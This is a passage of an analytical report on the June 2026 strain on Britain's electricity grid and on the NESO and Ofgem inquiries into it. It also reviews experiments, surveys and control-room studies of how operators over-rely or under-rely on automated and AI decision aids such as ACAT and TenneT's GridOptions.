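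NESO did not issue an Electricity Margin Notice (a request for companies to make more capacity available) for that evening. It issued notices for 24 and 26 June, its first in summer. It cancelled the one for 24 June shortly after 2 p.m. that day, according to LBC's *Britain’s grid operator makes fresh call for power as heatwave goes on*.

NESO's reserve target for 23 June is harder to establish than the forecast error. Rigzone's *UK Grid Issues Another Supply Warning* gives figures for 26 June, when NESO wanted an operating reserve of 700 megawatts and expected a shortfall of 671 megawatts. About 1,100 megawatts of generation could not count towards the reserve because of constraints on the transmission grid. Without these constraints, there would have been no shortfall, which supports NESO's decision to study reserve region by region.

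### NESO's account

NESO maintains that it met the rules. It explains in *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)* that the standards require steady frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, and that the narrower range of 49.8 to 50.2 hertz is an internal guideline for routine conditions. In July it said that the system had operated securely throughout.

The frequency figures support the first claim but can't establish the second, because frequency does not show whether lines are overloaded. The standards also rely on a regular assessment of frequency risks, which Britain introduced after a blackout in August 2019. Energy Live News' *NESO misses key grid-risk reports as scrutiny of operator deepens* reports that NESO was excused from producing the 2026 assessment because the previous one had taken too long.

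On 17 June, six days before the event, NESO began buying an extra 200 to 400 megawatts of a fast automatic response service because unexpected changes in power were increasingly pushing frequency outside the range of 49.8 to 50.2 hertz. NESO had not yet found the cause.

### The control-room staff's account

A group of NESO control-room engineers described a much worse situation, writing that they did not have control of the system and that "June 23 was simply another day". Watt-Logic's *Is Ofgem failing in its statutory duties* (2026) quotes their letter, in which they say they had spent two years asking Ofgem to make NESO prove that it can always work out how much energy the grid needs. That request is the closest the staff's published complaints come to blaming a forecast or a reserve calculation, and the quoted passage does not mention machine learning.

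Internal documents support part of the staff's account. Lyon recounts in *Who Investigates the Investigators?* that *The Times* saw a NESO report that listed five breaches of transmission limits, the largest by 700 megawatts. A second document, written within hours of the event, stated that "system security was compromised". NESO confirmed that both documents were genuine.

A breach of this kind can occur without any line being overloaded. If two lines that can each carry 1,000 megawatts together carry 1,700, neither is overloaded, but the pair is 700 megawatts over its N-1 limit because losing either line would overload the other. NESO could therefore keep supplying every customer even though one more failure could have caused serious trouble. The breaches are more worrying than the low frequency because a second problem could have turned a shortage of power into a cascade.

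Whistleblowers also alleged that corporate affairs staff at NESO had interfered in operational decisions to protect its reputation, and that managers had told operators to keep no record of changes to documents.

### What the investigators have found

NESO hired the law firm Eversheds Sutherland to investigate the whistleblowers' allegations. The firm interviewed 36 people, 28 of them senior control-room staff, and published its report on 19 October 2026. It found no evidence that anyone had told staff to delete, alter or suppress records. According to LBC's *Staff at Britain’s grid operator did not cover up blackout risks*, every witness denied that corporate affairs had directly interfered in control-room decisions.

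The Eversheds report was less reassuring about how NESO works. *NESO is Playing With Fire*, a critical essay by Turver, contains the longest published extracts. Eversheds found a log of five breaches of system limits that staff had no way to fix, either before or after a further failure. It found no voltage or stability logs for the week and could not find out why they were missing. It also described high stress in the control room and a gap between the engineers and senior executives. Some witnesses objected to NESO's public statement that the system was "not at risk".

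Eversheds' remit did not include deciding whether the grid was secure, as EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026) notes. Ofgem has ordered a separate technical review to help it answer that question. The terms require NESO to examine:

- how forecast errors in the key periods compared with the average and with errors in similar conditions;
- when the extent of the problem became apparent, and whether earlier indicators gave enough warning;
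- whether the grid met the N-1 rule and stayed within its transmission limits;
- whether staff could realistically have carried out the remedies that the review identifies, given the time and information they had.

NESO is conducting this review itself. Its review team works separately from the rest of the company and reports to non-executive directors, and Ofgem chairs a group that oversees it. This offers some protection against bias in NESO's favour, though less than an outside investigation would. Ofgem had also expressed a view before the work was done, stating in its July announcement of the review, *Review and investigation of energy system operation during extreme heat*, that there had never been any concern about meeting demand.

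So far Ofgem has identified extreme heat, higher demand, reduced generation and changing power flows to and from other countries as causes of the strain. It has not determined how much each contributed or whether the grid was secure. NESO must submit its final report by 11 December 2026, and Ofgem aims to publish its conclusions on security by 31 January 2027. Its findings on NESO's culture should follow by the end of March, according to UA.News' *Inquiry finds cultural and control problems at Britain’s Neso*.

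### Whether predictive AI contributed

Neither Ofgem, in its interim findings, nor Eversheds, in its published findings, blames machine-learned forecasts or reserve setting. Watt-Logic thinks NESO's demand forecast was probably the key to the event, but it is criticising the forecast's accuracy, and the same criticism would apply to a forecast made by hand.

Dynamic Reserve Setting, NESO's machine-learning model for reserve, is a more specific possible cause. NESO said in 2025 that the model had saved hundreds of megawatts per half-hour, and a smaller reserve could have left Britain with less to cover the error in the demand forecast. The model may also have performed badly in the heat, because tree models extrapolate poorly and, as Young reports, the June heatwave reached a record 37.7 degrees Celsius.

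But a larger reserve target would have helped only if NESO had acted on it early enough. Watt-Logic's industry sources say that by the evening NESO had called on every available plant. Raising the target at 18:30 would not have made more plants available. A higher target the day before might have led NESO to buy more imports, issue a margin notice or start slower plants, if any were available.

Three figures for each half-hour of 23 June would largely settle the matter: the reserve the model recommended, the reserve staff actually held, and the reserve the old lookup tables would have required. If the model recommended 400 megawatts less than the tables and staff followed it, the event would support the first hypothesis. If staff had already added to the model's figure, or if the model recommended more than the tables, the event would count against that hypothesis. Ofgem's terms cover forecasts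 and reserve services in detail but do not require the investigation to identify which figures came from machine learning, so the final report could easily leave this open.

Longer frequency records don't settle how NESO's reserve model affected frequency control either. Turver counted how often frequency left the 49.8 to 50.2 Hz range and found a rising trend until January 2025. The count dropped sharply in February, when NESO bought more automatic response, and rose again in 2026, with June the third-worst month on record. The model had probably begun to influence reserve by mid-2025, so these figures don't suggest that it improved everyday frequency control. They are also weak evidence that it did harm, because inertia was falling and solar capacity was growing at the same time.

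The British evidence on over-reliance is mixed. The engineers who wrote to Ofgem distrusted NESO's ability to calculate what the grid needed, but their distrust does not show how far staff relied on NESO's forecasts that evening. The event also raises the narrower question of why NESO issued no margin notice for the evening, even though demand had been above the day-ahead forecast since 8 a.m.

Staff may have relied too heavily on the forecast, had an updated forecast that looked better, or seen the problem and hesitated. Eversheds recommended changing a culture in which concern for NESO's reputation affected how people felt about issuing notices. If that concern delayed a warning on 23 June, the fault was organisational, and checking the software more carefully would not have corrected it. The answer to Ofgem's question about when the problem became apparent should help to distinguish these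 explanations.

### What a lack of official cases would show

These two inquiries cannot show whether an official investigation elsewhere has blamed AI for a grid failure. Even if none had, that would be fairly weak evidence of safety, partly because grid operators have given AI little direct control. Its mistakes can usually cause a blackout only through the actions of plants, relays and people.

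The arithmetic is also unhelpful. Suppose AI tools contribute to serious failures at a rate $r$ per grid per year, and investigators recognise and report a share $d$ of those cases. If there are no reported cases in $n$ grid-years of use, the data are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any rate up to about

$$r = \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

If 20 grids had each used such tools for three years, $n$ would be 60. With perfect reporting, the true rate could be as high as one serious failure per grid every 20 years. If investigators recognised only a quarter of the cases, it could be as high as one every five years.

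The value of $d$ is probably well below 1. The official inquiry into Winter Storm Elliott, for example, recorded PJM's forecast errors without separating the contribution of its neural networks from that of its other models and staff. An official report would probably likewise record an error in a learned reserve model as "insufficient reserve". NESO also does not publish its updated demand forecasts, and even investigators with access to staff and records may not get everything they need, as with NESO's missing logs from June.

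An inquiry could attribute a failure to AI with some confidence only if the operator had kept the model's inputs and output and a record of any changes staff made. Investigators could then rerun the day with an older method and see whether the grid would have been better prepared. Without that comparison, they can show that a forecast was wrong, but not whether machine learning made it worse.

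## Experiments on operators who work with automated advice

Experiments can test whether people do better with or without a faulty automated aid, which investigators can't do after a blackout because they can't rerun the event. Experimenters give the aid to one group but not another, plant errors in its advice, and count how many errors people catch. In most such experiments, people miss errors they had the means to catch. But the participants are usually students, the sessions last an hour or two, and the few studies of professionals give less consistent results.

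### How rare errors teach people not to check

Suppose a decision aid gives an operator 20 recommendations a shift, and one in 1,000 is wrong. The operator receives a wrong one about once every 50 shifts and has a 37% chance of receiving none in 50 shifts. If each check takes five minutes, checking every recommendation takes 100 minutes a shift, or about 83 hours for every error found.

Skipping some of those checks is reasonable. A check is worth making when

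$$p \, d \, L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, $d$ the chance that the check reveals the error, $L$ the cost of acting on the error, and $c$ the cost of the check. If five minutes of an operator's time costs \$8 and the check always works, it pays whenever an error would cost more than \$8,000. In a storm, $p$ might rise to one in 20, and the check would then pay for any error costing more than \$160.

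Experience pushes people towards checking too little. In a simple textbook model of learning, the operator's expectation of an error, $q$, moves a small step towards each outcome:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \alpha\,(e_t - q_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the recommendation is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $\alpha$ is the step size. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, an error raises the operator's expectation to about 1%, ten times the true rate. After about 230 correct recommendations, or 11 to 12 shifts, the expectation falls below the true rate, and it keeps falling until the next error. If errors come exactly 50 shifts apart, the operator underestimates the risk more than three-quarters of the time. An operator who reacts more strongly to each outcome forgets sooner. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the expectation falls below the true rate in just over two shifts.

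The model assumes that the operator notices every error. An operator who has stopped checking notices only errors with visible consequences, and many have none because of reserve and the N-1 rule. If one error in ten had a visible effect, this operator would see one every 500 shifts, or more than two years of work. Operators who check less therefore find fewer errors, which makes it seem safe to check even less.

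*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier experiments, concludes that people monitor automation too little when manual tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. An operator with several urgent tasks will naturally neglect to check automation that has always worked well. During a storm, grid operators have more urgent tasks just as the forecasts become less reliable.

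Habit and loss of practice reduce $d$, the chance that each remaining check reveals an error. After hundreds of approvals, an operator may open the right display without taking in what it shows. An operator who now works out one plan a shift instead of 20 needs 20 shifts to get the practice that one shift used to provide. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) similarly suggests that pilots who regularly fly by hand are probably better at monitoring the computer, but it gives no data.

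### Students with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an early test of these ideas in 1999. According to Aviation Today, it was the first study to directly compare the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details.

In simulated flights, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched a map and gauges, and had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that alerted them to these events and indicated which button to press. Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, the aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly. It gave no alert for six and false instructions for the other six. The experimenters had told students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

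| Average per student | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid was silent about | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| False instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. They followed 65% of the false instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that the instructions were wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (Skitka's discussion also gives 65% as their *accuracy* on the unannounced events, but the averages imply 59%.)

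These students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They underestimated the aid but still relied on it too much, so excessive trust is a poor explanation for their over-reliance. This illustrates Lee and See's point that people's reliance on automation doesn't always match their trust in it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. They don't seem to have used the freed attention elsewhere, since they tracked the target no better and found the experiment just as hard as the other group did.

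The aid still raised the overall score. People gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about 6 fewer on the twelve it got wrong. It was therefore worth having unless a mistake on those twelve does nearly twice as much harm as a mistake on the others. If an aid failed only once in 1,000 events and people behaved the same way, a mistake on one of its failures would have to do about 250 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake to cancel the benefit, or about 130 times if people caught none of the failures. These figures are rough, partly because the experimenters counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it. But if an ordinary mistake on a grid means a slightly expensive schedule and a rare one contributes to a blackout, the real ratio could easily be higher, and an aid can then improve nearly every measure of daily performance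 and still do more harm than good.

In a second experiment, Skitka's group tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. Across both groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of six false instructions. If two people each independently missed 31% of events, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The co-pilots in the pairs also had multiplication problems to solve, so they may have left the monitoring to their partners. This is discouraging for control rooms that rely on a colleague as a second check, particularly when that colleague has other work.

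Trained pilots made a similar mistake in a realistic simulator, according to Aviation Today. Before the flight, they were reminded that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When a warning system falsely announced a fire, nearly all shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a study by other researchers, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists.

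### What people learn from an error

Experiencing an automation error makes people more careful, but the effect can be surprisingly narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced alarms that failed to sound, while the others were only told that failures might occur.

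Participants who had experienced missed alarms monitored the plant more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they did not become more careful about the aid's diagnoses or follow fewer wrong ones. Similarly, a grid operator who has seen a demand forecast fail might check demand forecasts for months and still accept the security software's list of dangerous losses without checking it.

In another experiment, the same research group recorded how much of the relevant information 24 participants looked up before they accepted a diagnosis. Participants looked up too little, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to be the ones who checked least. But some who checked too little still avoided the error, so a control room that counts only mistakes will miss much of the over-reliance that precedes them. A log of the displays an operator opened before approving a recommendation would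 reveal more of it.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Researchers call one version of this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The idea is that more automation improves people's performance while it works but worsens it when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea, which rests on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when software recommends an action than when it only analyses the situation, and higher still when it carries out the action.

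The meta-analysis ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment and compared that ranking with people's performance. It used Kendall's tau, which without ties is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in which the more automated version gave better results and $D$ the number in which it gave worse ones. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take over. In six experiments that compared software for analysing a situation with software for choosing an action, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90.

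For a grid operator, this would mean that the greater danger begins when software goes from forecasting demand to recommending which plant to start. But the evidence for that boundary is limited, because apparently only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the −0.90 comes from those two. Tau also shows only the direction of an effect, so an average of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third.

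Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. They list those four alongside their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scope simulator, a complete replica of a plant's controls.

| Participants | Effect of more automation on routine performance | Effect on performance after a failure | Effect on situation awareness |
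|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their speciality | Worse | Not reported | None |
| Military personnel in a futuristic task | None | Not reported | None |
| Air traffic controllers | None | None | None |
| Airline pilots | Better | Not reported | Not reported |
| Licensed nuclear operators | None | Not reported | Better |

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what will probably happen next. The nuclear operators' situation awareness improved considerably as the software carried out more of the plant's procedures. This is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and it counts against the idea that automation always leaves operators out of the loop.

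The table gives little support to the lumberjack effect, but it also shows that researchers have seldom tested with experts the most important half of the prediction, which concerns what happens when the automation fails. Only the study of air traffic controllers reports this. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, set out to test the whole prediction with expert operators in realistic conditions, and concluded that the trade-off was absent. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. It is therefore unclear whether the results from students apply to complex plants, or to a grid, which is at least as complex as a nuclear plant.

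### An AI adviser in a simulated chemical plant

The best evidence on AI advice in a control room comes from a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups. The groups had different alarm displays and different guidance, ranging from paper procedures to an AI adviser.

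Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe the adviser and compare 25 people who used it with 23 who did not. It is an earlier kind of AI, with no language model. It uses a probability model of the plant to choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_s P(s \mid o, a)\, U(s)$$

where $o$ stands for the current readings, $s$ for a possible future state of the plant, and $U(s)$ for the value of that state, which is strongly negative for something like a tank explosion. It looks ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps.

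In one scenario, nitrogen flows into a tank too slowly and the pressure falls, although the automatic control is supposedly on. The adviser infers that the control has failed and recommends that the operator switch to manual and set the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A reinforcement-learning agent then suggests a flow of 5.6. The adviser discards any figure from the agent that is outside the range.

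People with the adviser responded faster in two of the three scenarios, but the groups did not differ significantly in the third, which was the most complex. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report lower workload, but the evidence is weaker. Participants with the adviser felt less frustrated, and their heart rates were slightly lower, though the heart rate difference was of borderline statistical significance. The overall workload score, which averages six kinds of demand, was about the same in both groups.

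The adviser also seems to have reduced situation awareness. When the experimenters interrupted participants with questions about the plant, those with the adviser scored lower on monitoring and on understanding their own interventions. But the groups did not differ when they rated their own awareness afterwards, so participants with the adviser apparently did not notice that they knew less.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest over-reliance as a cause of the lower awareness. This is plausible, since someone who follows instructions doesn't have to work out what is wrong. But people who fix a problem quickly also have less time and less reason to study it. The experimenters planned faults in the plant but not in the advice, so the experiment can't show whether lower awareness would have led anyone to follow a bad recommendation. They could test this by repeating the experiment with one plausible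 but wrong instruction near the end.

Other participants relied on the adviser very little. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many preferred the written procedures on their screens. Several did not immediately notice the adviser's suggestions. Some tried to follow both the procedures and the adviser, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the adviser. Others skipped steps in its instructions and so failed to fix the fault.

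A group average therefore combines people who followed the adviser closely with people who had abandoned it. Some participants used it only when they had no time for the full procedure. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend something similar, because the adviser is most useful under time pressure, but this works only if the adviser is reliable in emergencies.

### A recommender in a replica grid control room

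The test closest to real grid operation had only one participant. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tested a prototype called ACAT at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with a replica control room. Pandemic restrictions made working operators hard to recruit, so the participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities.

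ACAT recommends what to do when the grid breaches the N-1 rule. It compares the grid's current state with known stable states and works out the steps to reach one of them. A neural network then checks whether those steps would cause new problems. In 2022 it was an early prototype that handled only one test grid with a fixed layout.

The engineer solved each of seven scenarios twice over three part-days, once with ACAT and once without, and never saw the same scenario twice on one day. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a longer report on the same trial, reports that the engineer mostly ignored the tool. Interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it. On a five-point scale, the engineer's trust in ACAT averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 in five of the scenarios, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures.

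Much of this distrust was sensible. ACAT recommended cutting off customers too often, while the engineer managed every scenario without cutting off any. ACAT never suggested switching lines or starting idle plants, which operators do routinely. It also identified places on the grid by number rather than by the names operators use.

In a few cases, though, the engineer might have done better to pay more attention to ACAT. In one easy scenario, his solution required less costly changes to the grid when ACAT was available. That trial came before the one without ACAT, so memory of an earlier solution can't explain the difference. He still trusted the procedures more. In another scenario, he found a complete solution in a simulation but left out one step on the main console because he was too confident that it was unnecessary, and some equipment stayed outside its limits.

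In the hardest scenario, the ordinary software for checking equipment losses failed to find a solution, as MISO's state estimator had in 2003. The engineer had only the procedures and ACAT, but his trust in ACAT stayed much lower.

One engineer's behaviour is weak evidence about operators in general, especially since he got faster as he learned the test grid. He told the researchers that he had not seen enough of ACAT to judge its reliability. His caution may therefore be typical only of the first few days with a new tool. Over-reliance is a concern for later years, after hundreds of correct recommendations.

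### Under-reliance, and when to switch the AI off

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both faults in people with a strong incentive to avoid them. The researchers organised trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. Most of the systems used language models from 2024 and 2025, and their accuracy on the questions ranged from 30% to 80%. The format let the researchers record what people thought before they saw the AI's answer, though a trivia tournament is very different from a control room.

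For some questions, each team gave its own answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then made a final choice. Teams under-relied on the AI, failing to adopt a correct suggestion, in 3.9% of cases. They over-relied on it, giving up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion, in 1.7%. Either mistake lost a team 10 points in the game. On a grid, the more common mistake is not necessarily the worse one, because needlessly starting a reserve plant does much less harm than failing to start one that customers need.

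Partial agreement from the AI made matters worse. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of the two AI systems agreed with it, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time. An operator who expects a quiet evening and sees one of two forecasts agree could easily dismiss the other in the same way. When humans and AI disagreed, the AI systems' confidence scores were hardly better than chance at identifying who was right.

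Explanations that referred to specific clues in the question helped people abandon wrong answers. But people also trusted features such as quotations, even though other features better predicted a correct answer. The references in answers from CAISO's Genie could similarly lead a busy reader to think no check is necessary.

The result was different when teams had to decide in advance whether to let an AI answer by itself. This is closer to closed-loop control, because the AI acted before anyone could review its answer. Teams could silence an AI that performed badly, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing so. Over-reliance was more common than under-reliance, as teams acted too late in 73% of cases, after the AI may already have lost them points. Under-reliance was more extreme when it occurred. In the 18% of cases where teams acted too early, they did so by an average of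 about ten questions in a twenty-question game.

Gor and colleagues also found that, with practice, teams cut their share of wrong final answers from 28% to 18% over successive rounds. This fits the account of learning from errors, because the AI failed often and the players soon found out when it had. A grid operator whose aid is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations gets very little of this feedback.

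### How far these results apply to experts on long shifts

Students in Skitka's first experiment encountered a failure of the aid about every five and a half minutes. With 12-hour shifts, the operator in the opening example would encounter one about every 600 hours. At 180 shifts a year, the operator would need more than three years to encounter the twelve failures that each student saw in just over an hour. If rare failures make people careless, the experiment probably understates the problem, since the students had recent reminders to check and still did not.

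Checking was also unusually easy in that experiment, because the gauges were always right and could be read at a glance. A grid operator has no instrument that shows tomorrow's demand. Operators will therefore catch fewer errors than the students could, though not every error they miss would count as over-reliance.

Expertise, however, should help operators reject bad advice. The engineer who tested ACAT recognised immediately that cutting off customers was unnecessary, whereas a student with an hour's training might have accepted it. Operators also answer for real consequences, while Skitka's students took part for course credit. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine show that expertise is not always enough. But the nuclear operators' awareness improved, so the student results may not apply unchanged to professionals.

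Operators expect something to go wrong in a simulator, so a crew that arrives for a test will probably check more than it would at four in the morning on an ordinary shift. Once people find one planted error, they look for others, so perhaps only the first error gives a fair measure. If each of 20 operators meets a single planted error and six miss it, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. To show reliably that a tool raises the share of missed errors from 10% to 30%, researchers would need about 60 operators in each group, so several grid companies would probably have to pool their staff.

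None of these experiments followed the same operators for months, so none directly tests whether people check less as a tool becomes familiar. Grid companies could study this with their own records. A control room with five desks staffed around the clock has ten 12-hour shifts a day. At 20 recommendations a shift, it would receive 73,000 a year, and about 73 of those would be wrong if the error rate were one in 1,000. For each wrong recommendation, the company could look up which displays the operator had opened before accepting or rejecting it, and compare the first months of use with the third year.

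## Surveys and interviews of control-room staff

Grid companies have published very little about how often their operators check software's advice, so most of the evidence on reliance at work comes from surveys and interviews. NERC's November 2024 survey of 47 industry experts covered machine learning in grid operation. Load forecasting was the most advanced use they reported. 53% agreed that they would know when a system was giving a bad answer, and 28% agreed that they would not know what to do if it failed.

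If everyone answered both questions, those percentages represent 25 and 13 people. Even if NERC had picked its experts at random, the true figures could be anywhere from 39% to 67% for the first question and from 17% to 42% for the second. The respondents were also industry experts, who may not be the people on shift.

The 28% figure is probably more trustworthy than the 53%. People know whether they have a fallback procedure, and they have little reason to claim falsely that they don't. The 53% reflects respondents' predictions about their own alertness. Those predictions may be accurate for a crash or an absurd forecast, but a silent failure gives no sign that something is wrong. FirstEnergy's alarm system failed silently before the 2003 blackout, and its operators would probably have agreed with the survey statement that morning too.

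Some people NERC interviewed did not know that a tool they had named used machine learning, so surveys about AI probably miss some of its use. Someone who doesn't know that a forecast comes from a trained model also has no particular reason to doubt it when the weather is unlike anything in the training data.

### From checking to pressing the button

NERC also describes how reliance might grow. An operator at first checks each recommendation before acting on it, but after the software has been right many times, the operator gradually starts pressing the button without checking. This is nearly the same as the second hypothesis, and it fits what simple models of learning predict when errors are rare. However, NERC based this account on expert judgement and did not follow any operators over time.

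The drift would also be hard for a supervisor to recognise by watching the screen, because it would look much the same as growing skill. An operator who took five minutes to approve a recommendation in January and one minute in December might have stopped checking, or might have learned which two numbers matter.

Newer accounts come mostly from people other than operators. Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative reported on a private meeting of about 70 executives and engineers without attributing their comments. In T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*, utility managers talked mostly about inspecting equipment. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) describes a slightly older and larger survey, which asked 110 experts where machine learning research could advance, not about reliance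 on it.

A student thesis from Aalborg University in Denmark, *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), suggests that people form their trust in such systems before the systems enter service. If so, a company's promises about a tool might matter as much as the operators' later experience of it. However, the thesis rests on three interviews, one of them with a security researcher.

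### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. Its GridOptions tool is one of the first AI-based decision aids in a transmission control room. The tool checks for congestion (lines or transformers that would carry too much power) up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways to reroute the flow by switching substation equipment. An operator makes every decision and arranges the switching.

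Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, explain that GridOptions uses quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for good plans that differ from each other. In its textbook form, such a search sorts plans into kinds and keeps the best of each:

$$p_k^* = \arg\min_{p \in K_k} f(p)$$

Here $K_k$ is the set of plans of kind $k$, and $f(p)$ measures how bad plan $p$ is, for example by the worst overload it leaves. Suppose the best plan that switches one substation leaves a line at 103% of its limit, the best with two leaves it at 96%, and the best with three leaves it at 90%. An operator who sees all three plans can decide whether reducing the load from 96% to 90% is worth another switching action, which takes time and wears out equipment.

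The developers hope that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, because operators have to weigh several options instead of accepting or rejecting one. That seems sensible, but an operator could still habitually pick the first row. The options also rely on the same forecast, so if an overload is missing from that forecast, GridOptions would include a plan that fixes it only by chance, however many plans it offers.

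(A search like this doesn't need to learn from past data. The trial is therefore better evidence about how operators treat software's advice than about machine learning in particular.)

All eight of the tool's users, all senior operators, took part in the user study. They answered questions about AI and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, one operator at a time. Four needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two asked for help more often. Nobody failed a task. Three returned for a second session with freer tasks. Viebahn and colleagues chose two of these three because they had done especially well.

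| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

The operators were not very familiar with AI and were neutral about relying on it, but they thought it could help with their work. They disagreed about how much of its reasoning they needed to see. Their main reservation about GridOptions was its integration, which they rated lower than its other strengths. A workload of zero suggests that the tasks were too easy to distinguish a good tool from a very good one.

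Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested a case in which the AI gave poor advice. The study therefore shows that operators could use GridOptions and liked it, but not whether they would notice when its advice was wrong. Two of the five researchers also worked for TenneT, and operators may be more polite about a tool when colleagues ask about it.

One small observation from the second session is more directly relevant to reliance. Operators followed the steps the designers expected almost exactly, but sometimes skipped the last two, which were to open a substation drawing and read off the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. This shortcut is a sensible use of expertise when the substation is in its usual state, but when maintenance has changed the layout, it could be the first stage of the drift NERC describes.

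### What operators did during a shift

For the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight TenneT operators at work over two half-shifts and spoke directly with four. GridOptions was still at an early stage, and operators compared its suggestions with their own judgement.

The operators did a good deal of checking. In one case Koster describes, an operator saw the load on part of the grid reach 110% and began preparing a backup plan. He opened the forecast, which showed no congestion there, and concluded that it had missed something. When the load reached 120%, he simulated two ways to reroute the power, but neither solved the problem. Koster also describes a "quick and dirty" fix for a problem that nobody had forecast. A senior operator isolated a section of the grid and temporarily accepted more risk, then had to search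 several systems to find the cause.

Operators told Koster that forecasts, which ran only every one to three hours, were soon out of date and did not show why a problem would occur. They compared forecasts with live readings, weather and market prices because they were responsible for the decision. This is evidence against the idea that professionals stop checking a tool's output, at least when the tool's failures are visible.

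But operators needed time for this checking. During congestion, they concentrated on the immediate problem and sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loading. They would then be less likely to notice if a forecast for another region disagreed with a live reading.

Operators can also rely on a forecast by doing nothing. When market forecasts suggest that low prices will lead power plants to cut their output, TenneT's operators may wait for the congestion to clear on its own. If the forecast is wrong, they have lost time they could have used to negotiate with the plants. A log of accepted recommendations would not record this reliance, because the operators had no recommendation to accept.

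TenneT's operators also treat the N-1 rule as flexible. Koster reports that they may temporarily let the flow reach 100% to 120% of the N-1 limit. If one of two identical lines then failed, the other would have to carry up to 120% of its capacity. Operators judge how long the equipment could tolerate this, partly by whether it is an overhead line or an underground cable, which cools less easily. Breaches of the rule on a grid with AI tools may therefore be deliberate and have little to do with the tools.

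### Designs for working with the AI in both directions

GridOptions gives operators advice but doesn't let them request a reassessment. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a version that would. They listened to operators think aloud in two control-room sessions and concluded that how operators and the AI should work together depends on how much time is left.

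A day ahead, forecasts differ and there is time to explore. The operator might pick two of four forecasts, ask for a plan for each, and have the software test each plan against the other forecast. The textbook version of this idea chooses the plan whose worst result is least bad:

$$p^* = \arg\min_p \max_s O(p,s)$$

where $O(p,s)$ is the highest line loading that plan $p$ produces under forecast $s$. If plan A gives 90% under one forecast and 115% under the other, and plan B gives 98% and 99%, the rule picks plan B. It would help only if the actual weather resembled one of the forecasts.

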